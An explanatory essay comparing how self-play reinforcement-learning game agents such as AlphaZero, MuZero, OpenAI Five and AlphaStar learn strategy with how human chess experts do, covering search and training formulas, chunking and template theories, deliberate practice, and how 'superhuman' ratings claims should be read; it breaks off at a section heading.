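# How humans and reinforcement-learning agents acquire strategy, and whether their skill is comparable

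## How a self-play agent learns a strategy

Self-play reinforcement learning trains a game-playing program by having it play against copies of itself and adjusting it according to the results. Programs made this way have beaten leading human players at Go, StarCraft II and Dota 2. In the best-known case, DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest Go professionals, by four games to one in Seoul in March 2016. Experts had expected play at that level to be at least ten years away (Plaat, 2020, *Learning to Play*). When one person beats another at Go, onlookers credit the winner with knowledge of the game, judgement in unfamiliar positions and the sense not to fall for the same trick twice. It is harder to tell whether an agent that beats a champion has these qualities too, because it acquired its skill in a way that no person has. The answer depends largely on the details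 of its training.

In reinforcement learning, the *agent* is the program that chooses actions. It receives an observation (such as a Go board or the visible part of a battlefield), selects an action, and from time to time receives a *reward*, a number that the designers have attached to certain events. In chess, the reward usually comes only at the end of the game and is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Training aims to produce an agent that collects as much reward as possible on average. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) sets out the standard formulation, in which a reward can also count for a little less the further in the future it lies.

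The *policy* is the rule the agent uses to choose an action, given an observation. In all the systems below it is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. It usually outputs a probability for each available action. Most systems also learn a *value estimate*, a prediction of the result the agent will get from a given position. On the chess scale, a value near +1 means an almost certain win, and 0 means an even game.

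A chess agent that loses on move 60 receives a single reward of −1, which doesn't identify the moves that caused the loss. The training procedure has to distribute that penalty over sixty decisions, most of which may have been good.

### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go without using any human games. The same algorithm trained a separate network for each game. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes a program with two parts. A neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for every legal move and an estimate of the position's value. A *tree search* then uses those numbers to examine possible continuations before the program chooses a move. Plaat traces the pairing of search with evaluation back to a 1952 paper by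 Alan Turing. For decades, chess programs used this pairing with evaluations that people had largely written by hand, whereas AlphaZero learns its evaluation through training.

Training begins with random weights, so the moves in the first games make little sense. In each position the program runs 800 simulations. Each simulation starts from the current position, follows moves already in the search tree, and stops at the first position not yet in the tree. The network estimates the value of that position, and the search uses the estimate to update a running average for every move on the path. After 800 simulations, some moves from the current position have hundreds of visits and others have one or none. The program picks a move at random, with probability proportional to its visits, then does the same for the other side. This continues until the game ends and the winner is decided by the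 rules.

Which path a simulation follows matters a great deal, since 800 is a tiny number against the possible continuations. AlphaZero's search favours moves with a high average value, a high probability from the network and few visits so far. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, print the exact rule for MuZero, a later DeepMind system with a very similar search. At each step down the tree, the search takes the move with the highest score:

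score = Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n)

Q is the average value the search has found for the move so far, P is the probability the network assigned to the move, n is the number of visits to it, and N is the total number of visits to all moves from that position. The constant c sets the weight of the term after the plus sign. That term is large for a move with a high probability but few visits, and it shrinks with each visit to the move.

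Suppose c is 1.5 and the search has made 100 visits from some position. Move A has an average value of 0.10, a network probability of 0.50 and 60 visits, so its score is 0.10 + 1.5 × 0.50 × 10 / 61, or about 0.22. Move B has an average value of 0.05, a network probability of 0.30 and only 9 visits, so its score is 0.05 + 1.5 × 0.30 × 10 / 10, or 0.50. The search therefore examines B. If B's average stays at 0.05, each extra visit lowers its score, and after 17 more (assuming the search picks no other move in the meantime) A is ahead again. If the search finds a strong continuation after B instead, B's average rises and the search keeps visiting it. The value of 1.5 is illustrative. In MuZero, c grows slowly with the number of visits and is about 1.25 at 100 visits, where B would still score higher than A, 0.43 to 0.20.

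When a game is over, every position in it becomes a training example with two targets: the final result, z, and the share of visits that each move received from the search, π. Silver and colleagues adjust the weights so as to reduce this quantity, the *loss*:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π · log p + λ‖θ‖²

The squared term penalises the value estimate v for differing from the actual result. The sum over the moves in the position, taken with its minus sign, is smallest when the network's probabilities p equal the search's shares π. The last term, which is not specific to chess, discourages very large values of the weights θ, and λ is a small constant.

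Suppose the network valued a position at 0.2 and its side went on to win, which counts as 1. The squared error is (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64. Suppose it also gave three moves probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, while the search spent 70%, 20% and 10% of its visits on them. The cross-entropy between the two is about 0.89, and it would have been about 0.80 if the network had matched the search exactly. Gradient descent then changes every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, which moves the network's value towards the result and its move probabilities towards the search's. The updated network plays the next games, where its better guesses strengthen the search and so produce better targets for training.

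The rules of the game help keep self-play from simply feeding the network's mistakes back into it. When a simulation reaches checkmate, the search uses the true result instead of the network's guess, and every finished game also supplies a true result. Averaging probably helps too. Silver and colleagues plausibly suggest that the network's errors tend to cancel out over many evaluated positions, whereas the traditional chess engine method, which assumes that each side always plays its best move, can carry the single worst error all the way up to the decision. Self-play clearly does produce stronger play. *Mastering the game of Go without human knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only predecessor of AlphaZero, won 100 games to 0 against the published version of AlphaGo, which had defeated a champion.

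DeepMind calls this way of learning *tabula rasa*, though AlphaZero did not start completely blank. It had no human games or hand-written chess knowledge, but it had the complete rules, which its search used to work out the position after each move. Its designers also matched the network's layout to the grid of the board.

### Learning without the rules, and playing without search

MuZero looks ahead using three learned functions instead of the game's rules. The first converts the observation into a list of numbers called the hidden state. The second takes a hidden state and a candidate move and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. The third gives move probabilities and a value estimate for any hidden state. The search runs entirely on hidden states. These do not have to resemble a real board, because training only requires that the predictions, up to five moves ahead, match the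 rewards, results and search outputs from real games.

Schrittwieser and colleagues found that MuZero was as strong as AlphaZero in chess and shogi, and slightly stronger in Go. The same method also set a new record across 57 Atari video games, where the search has no simulator of the rules. While MuZero plays, the real game still enforces the rules, determines who won, and supplies the list of legal moves in the current position. MuZero has to learn what happens in the positions it considers only in its search. The phrase "without the rules", often used to describe how it learns, therefore slightly overstates what it does.

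The MuZero experiments also help show how much of the agent's skill comes from the network and how much from search. In Atari games, MuZero performed well even with a single simulation per move, which amounts to playing the network's first choice. "Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model" suggests that by the end of training the policy had learned much of what search could add. In Go, however, more search continued to improve play.

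OpenAI Five, which OpenAI built for the team game Dota 2, chooses its actions without search. Several times a second, its network takes the current observation as input and outputs probabilities over possible actions, from which the system samples one (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019, *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*). Dota 2 is played by two teams of five, and each team sees only part of the map. A game involves about 20,000 decisions, each among 8,000 to 80,000 possible actions.

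The agent learns through a *policy-gradient* method. As it plays, the training procedure compares what followed each action with the value estimate. It then adjusts the weights slightly, making the action more likely in similar situations if things went better than predicted and less likely if they went worse. The variant used, Proximal Policy Optimization, limits how much the policy can change in one update, so that one lucky batch of games doesn't ruin it.

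This is a coarser signal than AlphaZero gets. AlphaZero's search produces a recommendation covering every move in a position, while a policy-gradient update uses only the action the agent took. OpenAI made up for this partly with scale and partly with extra rewards. Team members who knew the game wrote a reward function that also counted events such as collecting resources and losing characters, and Berner and colleagues judge these additions important to the success of the training. The team left some decisions, including the order in which heroes buy items, to hand-written scripts. They also took a skilled agent trained with a three-minute horizon and lengthened the horizon, so that rewards further ahead counted for more. The agent improved up to the longest horizon they tried, which was between six and twelve minutes. So the method can connect an action with consequences thousands of steps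 later without searching that far ahead.

### Opponents of the right strength

A beginner who plays only champions loses every game, and if every game ends in −1, the beginner cannot tell from the results which moves were better. Self-play avoids this by matching the agent with an opponent of its own strength. At the start of training, a random network plays an equally random opponent, so one side wins, if only by accident. By the end, the network plays an opponent as strong as itself, which no human could be. In AlphaGo Zero, the best version so far generated all the training games, and a newer version replaced it only after winning 55% of their games against each other. In AlphaZero, the latest network played itself without having to pass this test.

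An agent that trains only against its latest copy can cycle through the same strategies, a known flaw that rock-paper-scissors illustrates. If the agent starts by always playing rock, it learns paper, then scissors, then rock again. Each new strategy beats the previous one, but after three rounds the agent is back where it began. Zhang and colleagues use a standard definition to separate the games where this can happen from those where it doesn't. A game is transitive if, whenever one strategy beats another and that one beats a third, the first also beats the third. Plain self-play is effective in transitive games because a win over the latest version implies a win over earlier versions, but it can cycle in non-transitive games.

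The usual remedy is to keep old versions as opponents. In *fictitious self-play* the opponent is drawn at random from all earlier versions, so an agent that has forgotten how to beat rock soon faces rock again and loses. OpenAI Five used a milder form, playing 80% of its games against its latest policy and 20% against older ones. Designers can also weight the draw. If x is the learner's chance of beating an old version, the weight x(1 − x) favours well-matched opponents. A version the learner beats half the time gets a weight of 0.25, and one it beats nine times in ten gets 0.09. A weight such as (1 − x)² favours the opponents the learner finds hardest.

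Double Oracle is a more deliberate method, which Zhang and colleagues illustrate with rock-paper-scissors. Its collection of strategies starts with rock, then adds paper, the best reply to rock, and scissors, the best reply to paper. Plain self-play would now go back to rock. Double Oracle instead solves the small game among the three stored strategies, finds that the safest opponent plays each a third of the time, and looks for a reply to that mixture. In their example, the reply is also an even mixture of the three, so the process has reached a Nash equilibrium, a state in which neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. No opponent can profit against the even mixture, but the mixture doesn't profit against any opponent either, even one who always plays rock. Training an agent to be hard to exploit therefore doesn't necessarily make it good at punishing weak play.

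StarCraft II is a real-time war game in which each player builds an economy and an army while seeing only part of the map, and its strategies are circular in this way. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019) describes an agent that first learned by imitating human replays, which was enough to beat the game's built-in "Elite" opponent in 95% of games. DeepMind then ran a *league*, a growing population of agents that played one another, with earlier members frozen and kept as opponents. In the first days, agents in the league favoured quick, risky rushes. Once counters to the rushes appeared, other strategies replaced them, such as building a bigger economy first.

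KDnuggets' *The Reinforcement-Learning Methods that Allow AlphaStar to Outcompete Almost All Human Players* (2019) describes the different roles of the agents in the later, stronger AlphaStar's league. Main agents, meant for real matches, train against themselves and frozen copies of every past player. Main exploiters train only against the main agents, to find their weaknesses. League exploiters train against all the past players, to find weaknesses in the league as a whole. An exploiter needs only one plan that works. Once it has one, the league keeps a frozen copy of it, which the main agents then have to learn to beat. The exploiter can then return to the version that merely imitates humans and start looking for another plan.

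This training requires an elaborate setup. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* reports that a league with three main agents, one for each of the game's playable races, produced Grandmaster-level play for all three, above 99.8% of officially ranked human players. *TStarBot-X* (2020), a public attempt to follow the same method with a small fraction of the computing, used one main agent and four exploiters. A league of any size prepares its main agents only for the exploits that its own exploiters happen to find.

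### Where the training positions come from

A self-play agent generates its own training data by playing, whereas much of machine learning uses data collected in advance. The agent's current policy therefore determines its *training distribution*, which is the situations it meets during training and how often it meets them. When the agent stops playing an opening, the positions that follow from it stop appearing in training, and the agent stops correcting its value estimates for them.

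Under the selection rule, the search can ignore a move completely if the network gives it a low enough probability. In MuZero's search, an unvisited move starts with Q at 0, so a move with a probability of 0.001 has a score of only 1.5 × 0.001 × √800, or about 0.04, even after 800 simulations, again with c = 1.5. If another move has an average value of 0.10, the search never tries the unvisited one. To counter this, AlphaZero's designers added random noise to the probabilities at the start of each search during training, which makes the search consider a few arbitrary moves. However, the noise applies only to the move about to be played, and a position that arises after five strange moves in a row will still be very rare.

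MuZero relies on the same effect. Its search doesn't check whether moves deep in the tree are legal because, as Schrittwieser and colleagues note, the network quickly learns not to predict moves that never occur in its training games. This works well for illegal moves, but the training procedure handles legal moves that the agent has stopped playing in much the same way.

Self-play can still cover a wide range of a game. Silver and colleagues found that AlphaZero discovered the twelve chess openings most popular with human players on its own and played each one often during training. It also convincingly beat Stockfish, then a champion chess program, in games started from each of these openings. This is good evidence that AlphaZero's chess was broad across the positions that arise when both sides play well, but it doesn't show how the network values positions that no strong player would allow.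 Attackers have since exploited such positions against Go programs.

Designers can widen the range of training situations by hand. OpenAI randomised which heroes appeared in each training game and which items they bought, and Berner and colleagues consider sufficiently varied training games necessary for coping with human opponents. Their agent still trained on only 17 of the game's 117 heroes. Learning also depends on recent games. In small-scale tests early in training, it slowed markedly when the games came from a policy about eight versions old, a lag of a few minutes in a project that ran for months. The agent learns best from the situations its current policy produces, which are the ones already most familiar to it.

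### What still runs after training

When training ends, the designers normally freeze the weights, so later matches don't change them. Two other things can still change from one move to the next.

AlphaZero searched for about 40 milliseconds per chess move in training and for up to a minute in its match against Stockfish, so it examined far more continuations with the same network. Longer searches can help even a system that has only learned an approximation of the rules. Schrittwieser and colleagues trained MuZero on Go with roughly 0.1 seconds of search per move and found that its play kept improving with up to 10 seconds. In the Atari games the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there. The search analyses the current position afresh, but it relies on the estimates of a network that is no longer learning. If those estimates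 are badly wrong for a whole class of positions, more simulations may only repeat the error until the search is deep enough to find a refutation.

The other is memory. OpenAI Five's network contains an LSTM, a component that carries a running summary of past observations from each step to the next, so its policy can depend on what the opposing team did ten minutes earlier. This allows *in-context adaptation*, a change of behaviour in response to recent experience while the weights stay fixed. AlphaZero's network receives only the last eight board positions and a few other facts about the game state, such as castling rights, with no information about who the opponent is or how the previous game went.

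An agent with frozen weights can look more adaptable than it is. In its first matches against StarCraft professionals, DeepMind used a different agent for each game, drawn from the most effective mixture of strategies in the league. One of the professionals, Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, remarked afterwards on the different strategies he had met in almost every game. The strategies varied at least partly because he was playing a different network each time, though to him it would have looked like a single inventive opponent.

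OpenAI's Dota 2 agent needed more training to learn a changed version of the game. Dota 2's publisher revises the game from time to time, so OpenAI's engineers developed ways to transfer the agent's old weights into a modified network and continue training, a process they called "surgery". They moved the agent to a new version of the game eight days before it beat the world champions, team OG. OG's players also had to adjust to new versions, but they could do so without anyone restarting their training.

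### Agents trained from scratch and reasoning models

The systems described so far are specialists, and most of them began with random weights. Since 2024, discussions of machine strategy have also included the *reasoning model*, a language model trained, largely by reinforcement learning, to write out reasoning before it answers or acts. It first learns from people, by predicting the next word across an enormous body of text that includes rulebooks, opening manuals, annotated games and discussions of them. Reinforcement learning then commonly rewards the model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematical problem or code that passes its tests. This training often involves no opponent, and so no self-play in the sense used here.

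AlphaZero and reasoning models choose moves in very different ways. AlphaZero searches tens of thousands of positions a second and discards illegal moves before it chooses. A reasoning model by itself writes text about the position, word by word. The text can include candidate moves and replies, and it serves as the model's memory, but nothing guarantees that it describes the board correctly or that the final move is legal. However, a reasoning model can be given the written rules of a new game and asked for a move, while AlphaZero can't take in written rules. Its designers had to train a new network even to switch from chess to shogi.

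Evidence about one kind therefore transfers poorly to the other. When AlphaZero plays a well-known opening, it discovered that opening by playing against itself. A reasoning model that plays the same moves was very probably trained on text that contains them, along with human players' reasons for them. AlphaStar falls between the two. It learned its first strategies from human replays and improved on them by reinforcement learning, but the replays were all of StarCraft, the only game it could play.

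## How a human expert learns a strategy

Nobody has a record of every game a grandmaster learned from, as engineers can have for a self-play agent, so psychologists infer how people learn strategy by testing players of different strengths. They have favoured chess partly because its Elo ratings put skill on a single numerical scale. A player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about 91% of the points against them.

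### What a master sees in five seconds

Much of this research goes back to Adriaan de Groot, a Dutch psychology student and international chess player. Between 1938 and 1943, he showed players, including two world champions, an unfamiliar position from a real game and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move as if they were in a tournament (*Thought and choice in chess*, 1978). According to Chess Life (2018), he collected some of the data from masters aboard a steamer to Buenos Aires.

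De Groot found no large difference between chess champions and other players in how many moves they considered or how deeply they followed them. Masters considered better moves, while weaker players spent a lot of time analysing bad ones. A much clearer gap appeared when he showed players a position for two to five seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. His grandmaster put 93% of the pieces on the right squares, as the psychologist Fernand Gobet (1998) recounts in *Expert Memory*. The weakest subject, a good club player, barely managed 50%.

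Chase and Simon (1973), in *Perception in Chess*, tested whether grandmasters just have better memories. They compared a master, a good club player and a beginner, who each looked at a position for five seconds and then reconstructed it from memory. From middle-game positions with about 25 pieces, the master placed about 16 correctly, the club player eight and the beginner four. When the researchers scattered the pieces at random, the master did no better than the others, and all three did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

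Chase and Simon tested only three players and missed a small effect of skill on recall of random positions. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) gathered 13 experiments that used random boards. The strongest group recalled more than the weakest in all of them except Chase and Simon's. If skill made no difference, a result at least that lopsided would have a probability of 0.0017. Players recall about one more piece per 400 rating points on random boards, compared with about five more on real positions.

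Chase and Simon explained their results in terms of *chunks*, familiar groups of pieces that a player remembers as single units. Short-term memory holds only about seven items. A beginner who stores each piece separately soon reaches that limit, whereas a master can store a castled king, the rook beside it and the pawns in front of it as one item.

Chase and Simon located the boundaries between chunks by timing the players as they placed the pieces. In a second task, the players copied a position that stayed in view, glancing back at it whenever they liked. They rarely paused for more than two seconds between pieces placed after the same glance, so Chase and Simon treated any longer pause in the memory task as a boundary between chunks. Pieces within a chunk tended to defend one another, stand side by side or share a colour and type. Pieces on opposite sides of a boundary had these links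 at rates much closer to chance.

The master's first chunk in a middle-game position was larger than the beginner's, as the theory predicted, averaging 3.8 pieces to the beginner's 2.4. The theory also predicted that everyone would recall about the same number of chunks, but the master recalled 7.7 per position and the beginner 5.3. Chase and Simon suspected that the master either organised chunks into larger structures or filled some gaps from general knowledge of chess.

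Chunks also help explain how masters find good moves without searching more than other players. In the chunking theory, a player who recognises a pattern recalls a move that often goes with it, then examines that move. Players begin by working moves out slowly and consciously, and after years of practice they see them almost at once.

Gobet reports estimates that an expert needs 10,000 to 100,000 patterns, and says that each takes about eight seconds to learn. At that rate a player could memorise 50,000 patterns in 111 hours, yet under the same theory expertise takes at least ten years. Memorisation therefore can't account for most of that time. A player also has to come across the patterns and learn which moves and plans go with them.

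### From chunks to templates

Players seem to store a position in more than short-term memory, because a distraction should wipe out anything held only there, yet it barely affects their recall. Gobet describes an experiment in which Neil Charness made players wait 30 seconds before rebuilding a position, and gave some of them another task in the meantime. Their recall fell by only 6 to 8%. It fell only slightly even when the task was to find the best move in a different position.

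In *Templates in chess memory*, Gobet and Simon (1996) set a harder test by showing players up to five positions in a row, for five seconds each. Strong players recalled more pieces than the original theory allowed. One master trained himself to recall up to nine boards and put as many as 160 pieces back correctly, whereas seven chunks of four pieces would have given him 28.

To explain this, Gobet and Simon proposed that a player who has met a type of position many times develops a *template* for it. A template has a fixed core, which is a large chunk, and *slots* for the details that vary. For the King's Indian Defence, a common opening, the core might contain the locked pawns in the centre and Black's castled king, with slots for the pieces that different players put on different squares. The template can also hold plans, such as Black's usual attack on the white king. Filling a slot takes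 less than a second, so a player who recognises the type of position can store most of the rest quickly.

The theory has also had some success with beginners. For *In Search of Templates* (2001), Gobet and Jackson trained two people who knew almost nothing about chess to memorise positions over fifteen sessions. Their recall and the size of their chunks both grew as a power function, as the theory predicts. But the study had only two participants and tested their memory for positions, so it falls far short of showing how someone learns to win games.

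Psychologists disagree about how much of an expert's memory depends on visual patterns. The Psychonomic Society's *Knowledge is still power* describes work by David Lane and Yu-Hsuan Chang, who argue that part of experts' advantage comes from strategic knowledge, including knowledge that applies to boards with no visible pattern in common. Experts' small advantage on random boards is evidence against explaining their memory by strategic understanding alone, since a random board has no strategy to understand. A large store of chunks could still help there, because it will occasionally match a few pieces by chance. Gobet compared four theories of expert memory and concluded that template theory fits the evidence best. He helped devise that theory, but his objection that several of its rivals are too vague to yield a prediction is fair.

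### Experts also look ahead

Dennis Holding, one of the chunking theory's main critics, argued that masters play better because they search more and better, evaluate the resulting positions more accurately, and know more. The template theory also includes a role for search. Gobet's *A pattern-recognition theory of search in expert problem solving* (1997) suggests that templates help players store what they find while searching, and let them think ahead from one type of position to another as well as move by move.

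In chess it is hard to measure how far ahead someone has looked. Van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, used a simpler game that was new to their players. Two people take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The researchers built a computer model of a player that scores a position by adding up weighted features, such as three pieces in a row, and then searches ahead along the most promising lines. It also leaves out some features at random to imitate human mistakes. By fitting the model to a person's moves, the researchers could estimate how far ahead that person planned, how often they overlooked something and how well they judged positions. The model correctly predicted 41% of moves it had not been fitted to, far more than chance.

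Thirty people then played for five sessions and gained about 90 Elo points. The researchers attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention. The players' judgement of positions did not improve and may have got slightly worse. The 1,000 users of a phone version also came to plan more deeply over 100 games. Their judgement started out poorer than the laboratory players' and did improve.

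Deeper planning doesn't always produce better play. In another experiment, 30 people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move. They planned further ahead when they had more time, but played no better. According to the model, they also overlooked more features at the longest time limit, which cancelled out the benefit.

These players had only a few hours of practice at a fairly simple game, so the results apply more to the early stages of learning than to grandmasters. The estimated planning depth, four to six moves, also depends on the model. It was greater than the players' own accounts suggested, and it fell when the researchers let the model stop searching once its choice was unlikely to change. The increase in depth with practice is a firmer finding, because it remained when the researchers changed the model. Better players were also better at reconstructing the features that the model uses to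 judge a position. Van Opheusden and colleagues suggest that players who recognise features faster can evaluate more positions in the same time, and so look further ahead. If so, pattern recognition is one cause of deeper search rather than an alternative to it.

Studies of chess at different speeds suggest that a grandmaster's quick move is usually good, but that extra time prevents some mistakes. In *The Roles of Recognition Processes and Look-Ahead Search in Time-Constrained Expert Problem Solving* (1996), Gobet and Simon studied matches in which Garry Kasparov, then world champion, played several masters at once and so had far less time per move than they did. He performed only about 100 rating points below his usual level, which they took as evidence that his skill depended mainly on recognition. Still, a 100-point drop lowers a player's expected score against an equal opponent from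 50% to 36%. In *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search* (2003), Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst used a computer to find grandmasters' mistakes, and found more and larger ones in rapid games than in slow ones.

### How much does practice explain?

The psychologist Anders Ericsson argued that what players do with their ten years matters more than the number of years. *The Role of Deliberate Practice in the Acquisition of Expert Performance* (1993), which he wrote with Ralf Krampe and Clemens Tesch-Römer, defines *deliberate practice* as activity designed, usually by a teacher, to improve particular aspects of performance. It requires full concentration, feedback and a chance to try again, and playing for fun doesn't count. The researchers asked violin students in Berlin to estimate how long they had practised alone. By these estimates, the best group had practised for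 about 7,400 hours on average by the age of 18, a good but less outstanding group for 5,300, and students training as music teachers for 3,400.

In *The Role of Deliberate Practice in Chess Expertise* (2005), Charness and colleagues found that serious solitary study was the best predictor of a chess player's rating. Grandmasters reported about 5,000 hours of it in their first ten years of serious play, nearly five times as much as intermediate players.

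Researchers disagree about how much of the variation in performance deliberate practice explains. In *Deliberate Practice and Performance in Music, Games, Sports, Education, and Professions* (2014), Brooke Macnamara, David Hambrick and Frederick Oswald pooled the available studies and found that it accounted for 26% of the variation in games, 21% in music and 18% in sports. The figure for games corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, which is strong by the standards of psychology but leaves most of the variation unexplained. Ericsson objected that many of the pooled studies counted activities that no teacher had designed, and so did not measure deliberate practice as he had defined it.

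A stricter definition would probably raise the figure, but the increase would have to be large to make practice nearly sufficient. In a 2007 study of Argentine chess players, Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli found one who had reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice and another who had needed more than 23,000. Talent could explain such a gap, but so could differences in the age at which players start, the quality of their teaching and how accurately they remember their hours. The correlations also don't show that practice causes all the improvement it accompanies, since people who improve quickly have more reason to keep practising.

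### When the familiar answer isn't enough

Two people can practise equally hard and become different kinds of expert. *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986), by the psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki, distinguishes routine experts from adaptive experts. A *routine expert* solves familiar types of problem quickly and accurately but struggles when the problem changes. An *adaptive expert* also understands why a procedure works, and can therefore modify it or invent a new one. Their example of routine expertise was skilled abacus users, who can calculate very quickly without being able to explain the method. Hatano and Inagaki thought people were more likely to become adaptive experts if their tasks varied, if mistakes had minor consequences and if those around them valued understanding as well as quick results.

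A chess player who has memorised an opening may be a routine expert in it, able to play the moves without understanding their purpose. The player's response to the opponent's first unexpected move shows whether they have that understanding. Even strong players sometimes miss a better solution because a familiar one comes to mind first.

In *Mind over Machine* (1986), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart argued that mastery rests on intuition. They described five stages from novice to expert. A novice at chess follows explicit rules, such as counting a queen as nine points and a rook as five when considering an exchange. Experts, on this account, no longer apply rules, even unconsciously. They see what to do because they have been in so many similar situations. As evidence, the brothers described how Julio Kaplan, an International Master, played at five seconds a move while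 adding up numbers he heard at about one per second. He more than held his own against a slightly weaker master.

This result comes from one player, and mental arithmetic may not interfere much with the visual imagination that chess players use to look ahead. The brothers themselves accepted that experts deliberate when they have time and the decision matters, though they saw this as reflecting on an intuition rather than calculating. Others have replied that deliberation does more than that, particularly in unusual situations, where the experience behind the first idea may not apply. *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making* (2012), by Jerad Moxley, Ericsson and colleagues, compared the first move that chess players mentioned with the one they finally chose. Thinking longer improved the moves of both experts and weaker players, on easy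 and hard problems alike. So deliberation is a normal part of expert play, at least in tactical positions with a clear best move.

Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career documenting errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein had studied firefighters whose quick decisions were often right. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they agreed on two conditions for trusting a person's first idea. The environment must contain regular cues to what will happen next, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn those cues. Firefighters can meet both conditions, but someone who forecasts politics decades ahead meets neither. Kahneman and Klein also warn that confidence is a poor guide to whether an intuition is sound.

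Chess easily meets the first condition because it has fixed rules and a definite result. The second is harder to meet because a human player, like a self-play agent, has to work out which of many moves lost the game.

### The same steps in self-play

A master who looks at a position recognises familiar patterns, and a few candidate moves come to mind. The move probabilities from AlphaZero's network serve much the same purpose. Both then examine the most likely moves more closely, but De Groot's grandmasters seldom looked at more than 100 continuations before choosing, far fewer than AlphaZero examines in a second.

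Practice also changes human players and AlphaZero in a similar way. AlphaZero's network learns to immediately suggest moves that the program first had to search for. This closely resembles the shift from slow reasoning to fast perception that Chase and Simon describe in human players. Van Opheusden and colleagues propose algorithms like AlphaZero as models of how people learn to plan, but had not yet tested the idea.

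After a defeat, a serious player goes back over the game, often with a stronger player or a computer, to find the move where it went wrong. The player might conclude that they attacked before their king was safe, and can apply that lesson to positions that look quite different. AlphaZero also trains on the games it loses, but its training includes no step that identifies the decisive mistake or the reason for it.

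Human players also decide what to work on. A chess player who keeps losing rook endgames can spend a month practising only those. A self-play agent practises whatever positions its current policy leads to, unless its designers intervene. The closest equivalent to a coach is an exploiter agent in AlphaStar's league. But the designers trained it to find the main agent's weaknesses, and the main agent can learn about a weakness only by losing games to the exploiter.

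A coach can explain a pupil's weakness in one sentence. The pupil can also read books about games that other people lost long ago and learn why they lost. AlphaZero had no such help. AlphaStar started from human replays, which recorded good players' actions but not their explanations.

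## What "human-level" measures when an agent beats an expert

People and self-play agents learn so differently that the simplest way to compare them is to have them play each other. When an agent wins, its developers often call it human-level or superhuman. Either claim needs to specify a task, a group of players, the conditions and a measure. An agent is *human-level* if it matches those players on that measure, at that task and under those conditions. A chess program might score 50% against grandmasters when each side has one minute, and lose every game when each side has two hours. An accurate description of it would be "as good as grandmasters at one-minute chess", because "human-level at chess" would mislead readers about the longer games.

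### Turning wins into rating points

The Elo system provides a common scale for the score. Its formula links the ratings of two players, A and B, to the result A should expect:

E = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A) / 400))

E is A's expected score per game, with a win counting as 1 and a draw as 0.5, and R_A and R_B are the ratings. Equal ratings give 0.5, and a lead of 200 points gives about 0.76. The formula also works in reverse. In a match without draws, the results imply this lead for A:

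lead = 400 · log₁₀(wins / losses)

Generals.io is an online war game in which two players spread their armies across a grid, seeing only the squares near their own, until one captures the other's general. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent for it by plain self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. Straka's account of the project, *Superhuman Generals.io agent from self-play reinforcement learning* (2026), lists the agent's results against the two highest-ranked human players. The agent beat shimatetsu 27–12 and Mithraaaa 172–58. Its combined record of 199–70 corresponds to a lead of just over 181 rating points, calculated as 400 × log₁₀(199/70).

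The two separate records give leads of about 141 and 189 points, and the combined figure mostly reflects results against the player who played more. A later count by Straka and colleagues covers all the accounts the two players are known to use, up to September 2026. In that count, the agent's record is 32–18 against shimatetsu and 189–67 against Mithraaaa, which lowers its combined lead to 166 points. With only 50 games against shimatetsu, the agent's true win rate against him could be as low as 51%.

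These were ordinary rated games, and both players knew they were facing a program. Each side could make one move every half second, so the agent couldn't win by moving more often. But it had an exact record of the last enemy army it had seen on each square, which a person would have to remember.

Straka and colleagues call the agent superhuman because it also came first in ten weekly rankings in a row and won most of its games against players at every level, from 88% against the lowest-rated group to 70% against the highest. This is an unusually precise use of the word, though their confidence that the agent ranked first depends on how they calculate the ratings. After each game, an Elo rating changes by at most K points, and a larger K gives more weight to recent games. They recalculated the ratings thousands of times from random selections of days. Another player matched or overtook the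 agent in 0.3% of these repetitions with K at 10, and in 25% with K at 40. The agent has since fallen to second on the ladder, according to Straka, who had published the code for others to build on.

### When a single rating misleads

Elo ratings describe strength with a single number, so they predict results poorly when strategies beat one another in a circle. Suppose A beats B in 90% of games, B beats C in 90%, and C beats A in 90%. If all three play each other equally often, they end up with about the same rating, and the formula predicts an even contest for every pair, even though one side wins 90% of the games.

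The error can be larger if A and C never meet. The results put A 382 points above B and B 382 points above C, so the formula gives A a 98.8% chance of beating C, when A's real chance is 10%.

An agent with a high average rating can therefore still lose regularly to a particular opponent, so it is useful to check its results against individual opponents. Straka and colleagues list 24 opponents who played the Generals.io agent at least ten times in two months, and the agent had a winning record against every one. It could still be vulnerable to a style that none of them used, and researchers have trained attackers to find styles that beat other agents.

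Ratings from games between programs need especially careful interpretation. After OpenAI Five's public matches, OpenAI trained a new Dota 2 agent from scratch, and Berner and colleagues report that it beat the old one in over 98% of games. That is an Elo lead of at least 676 points, but the new agent wouldn't necessarily do that much better against people.

### AlphaStar's ten wins and one loss

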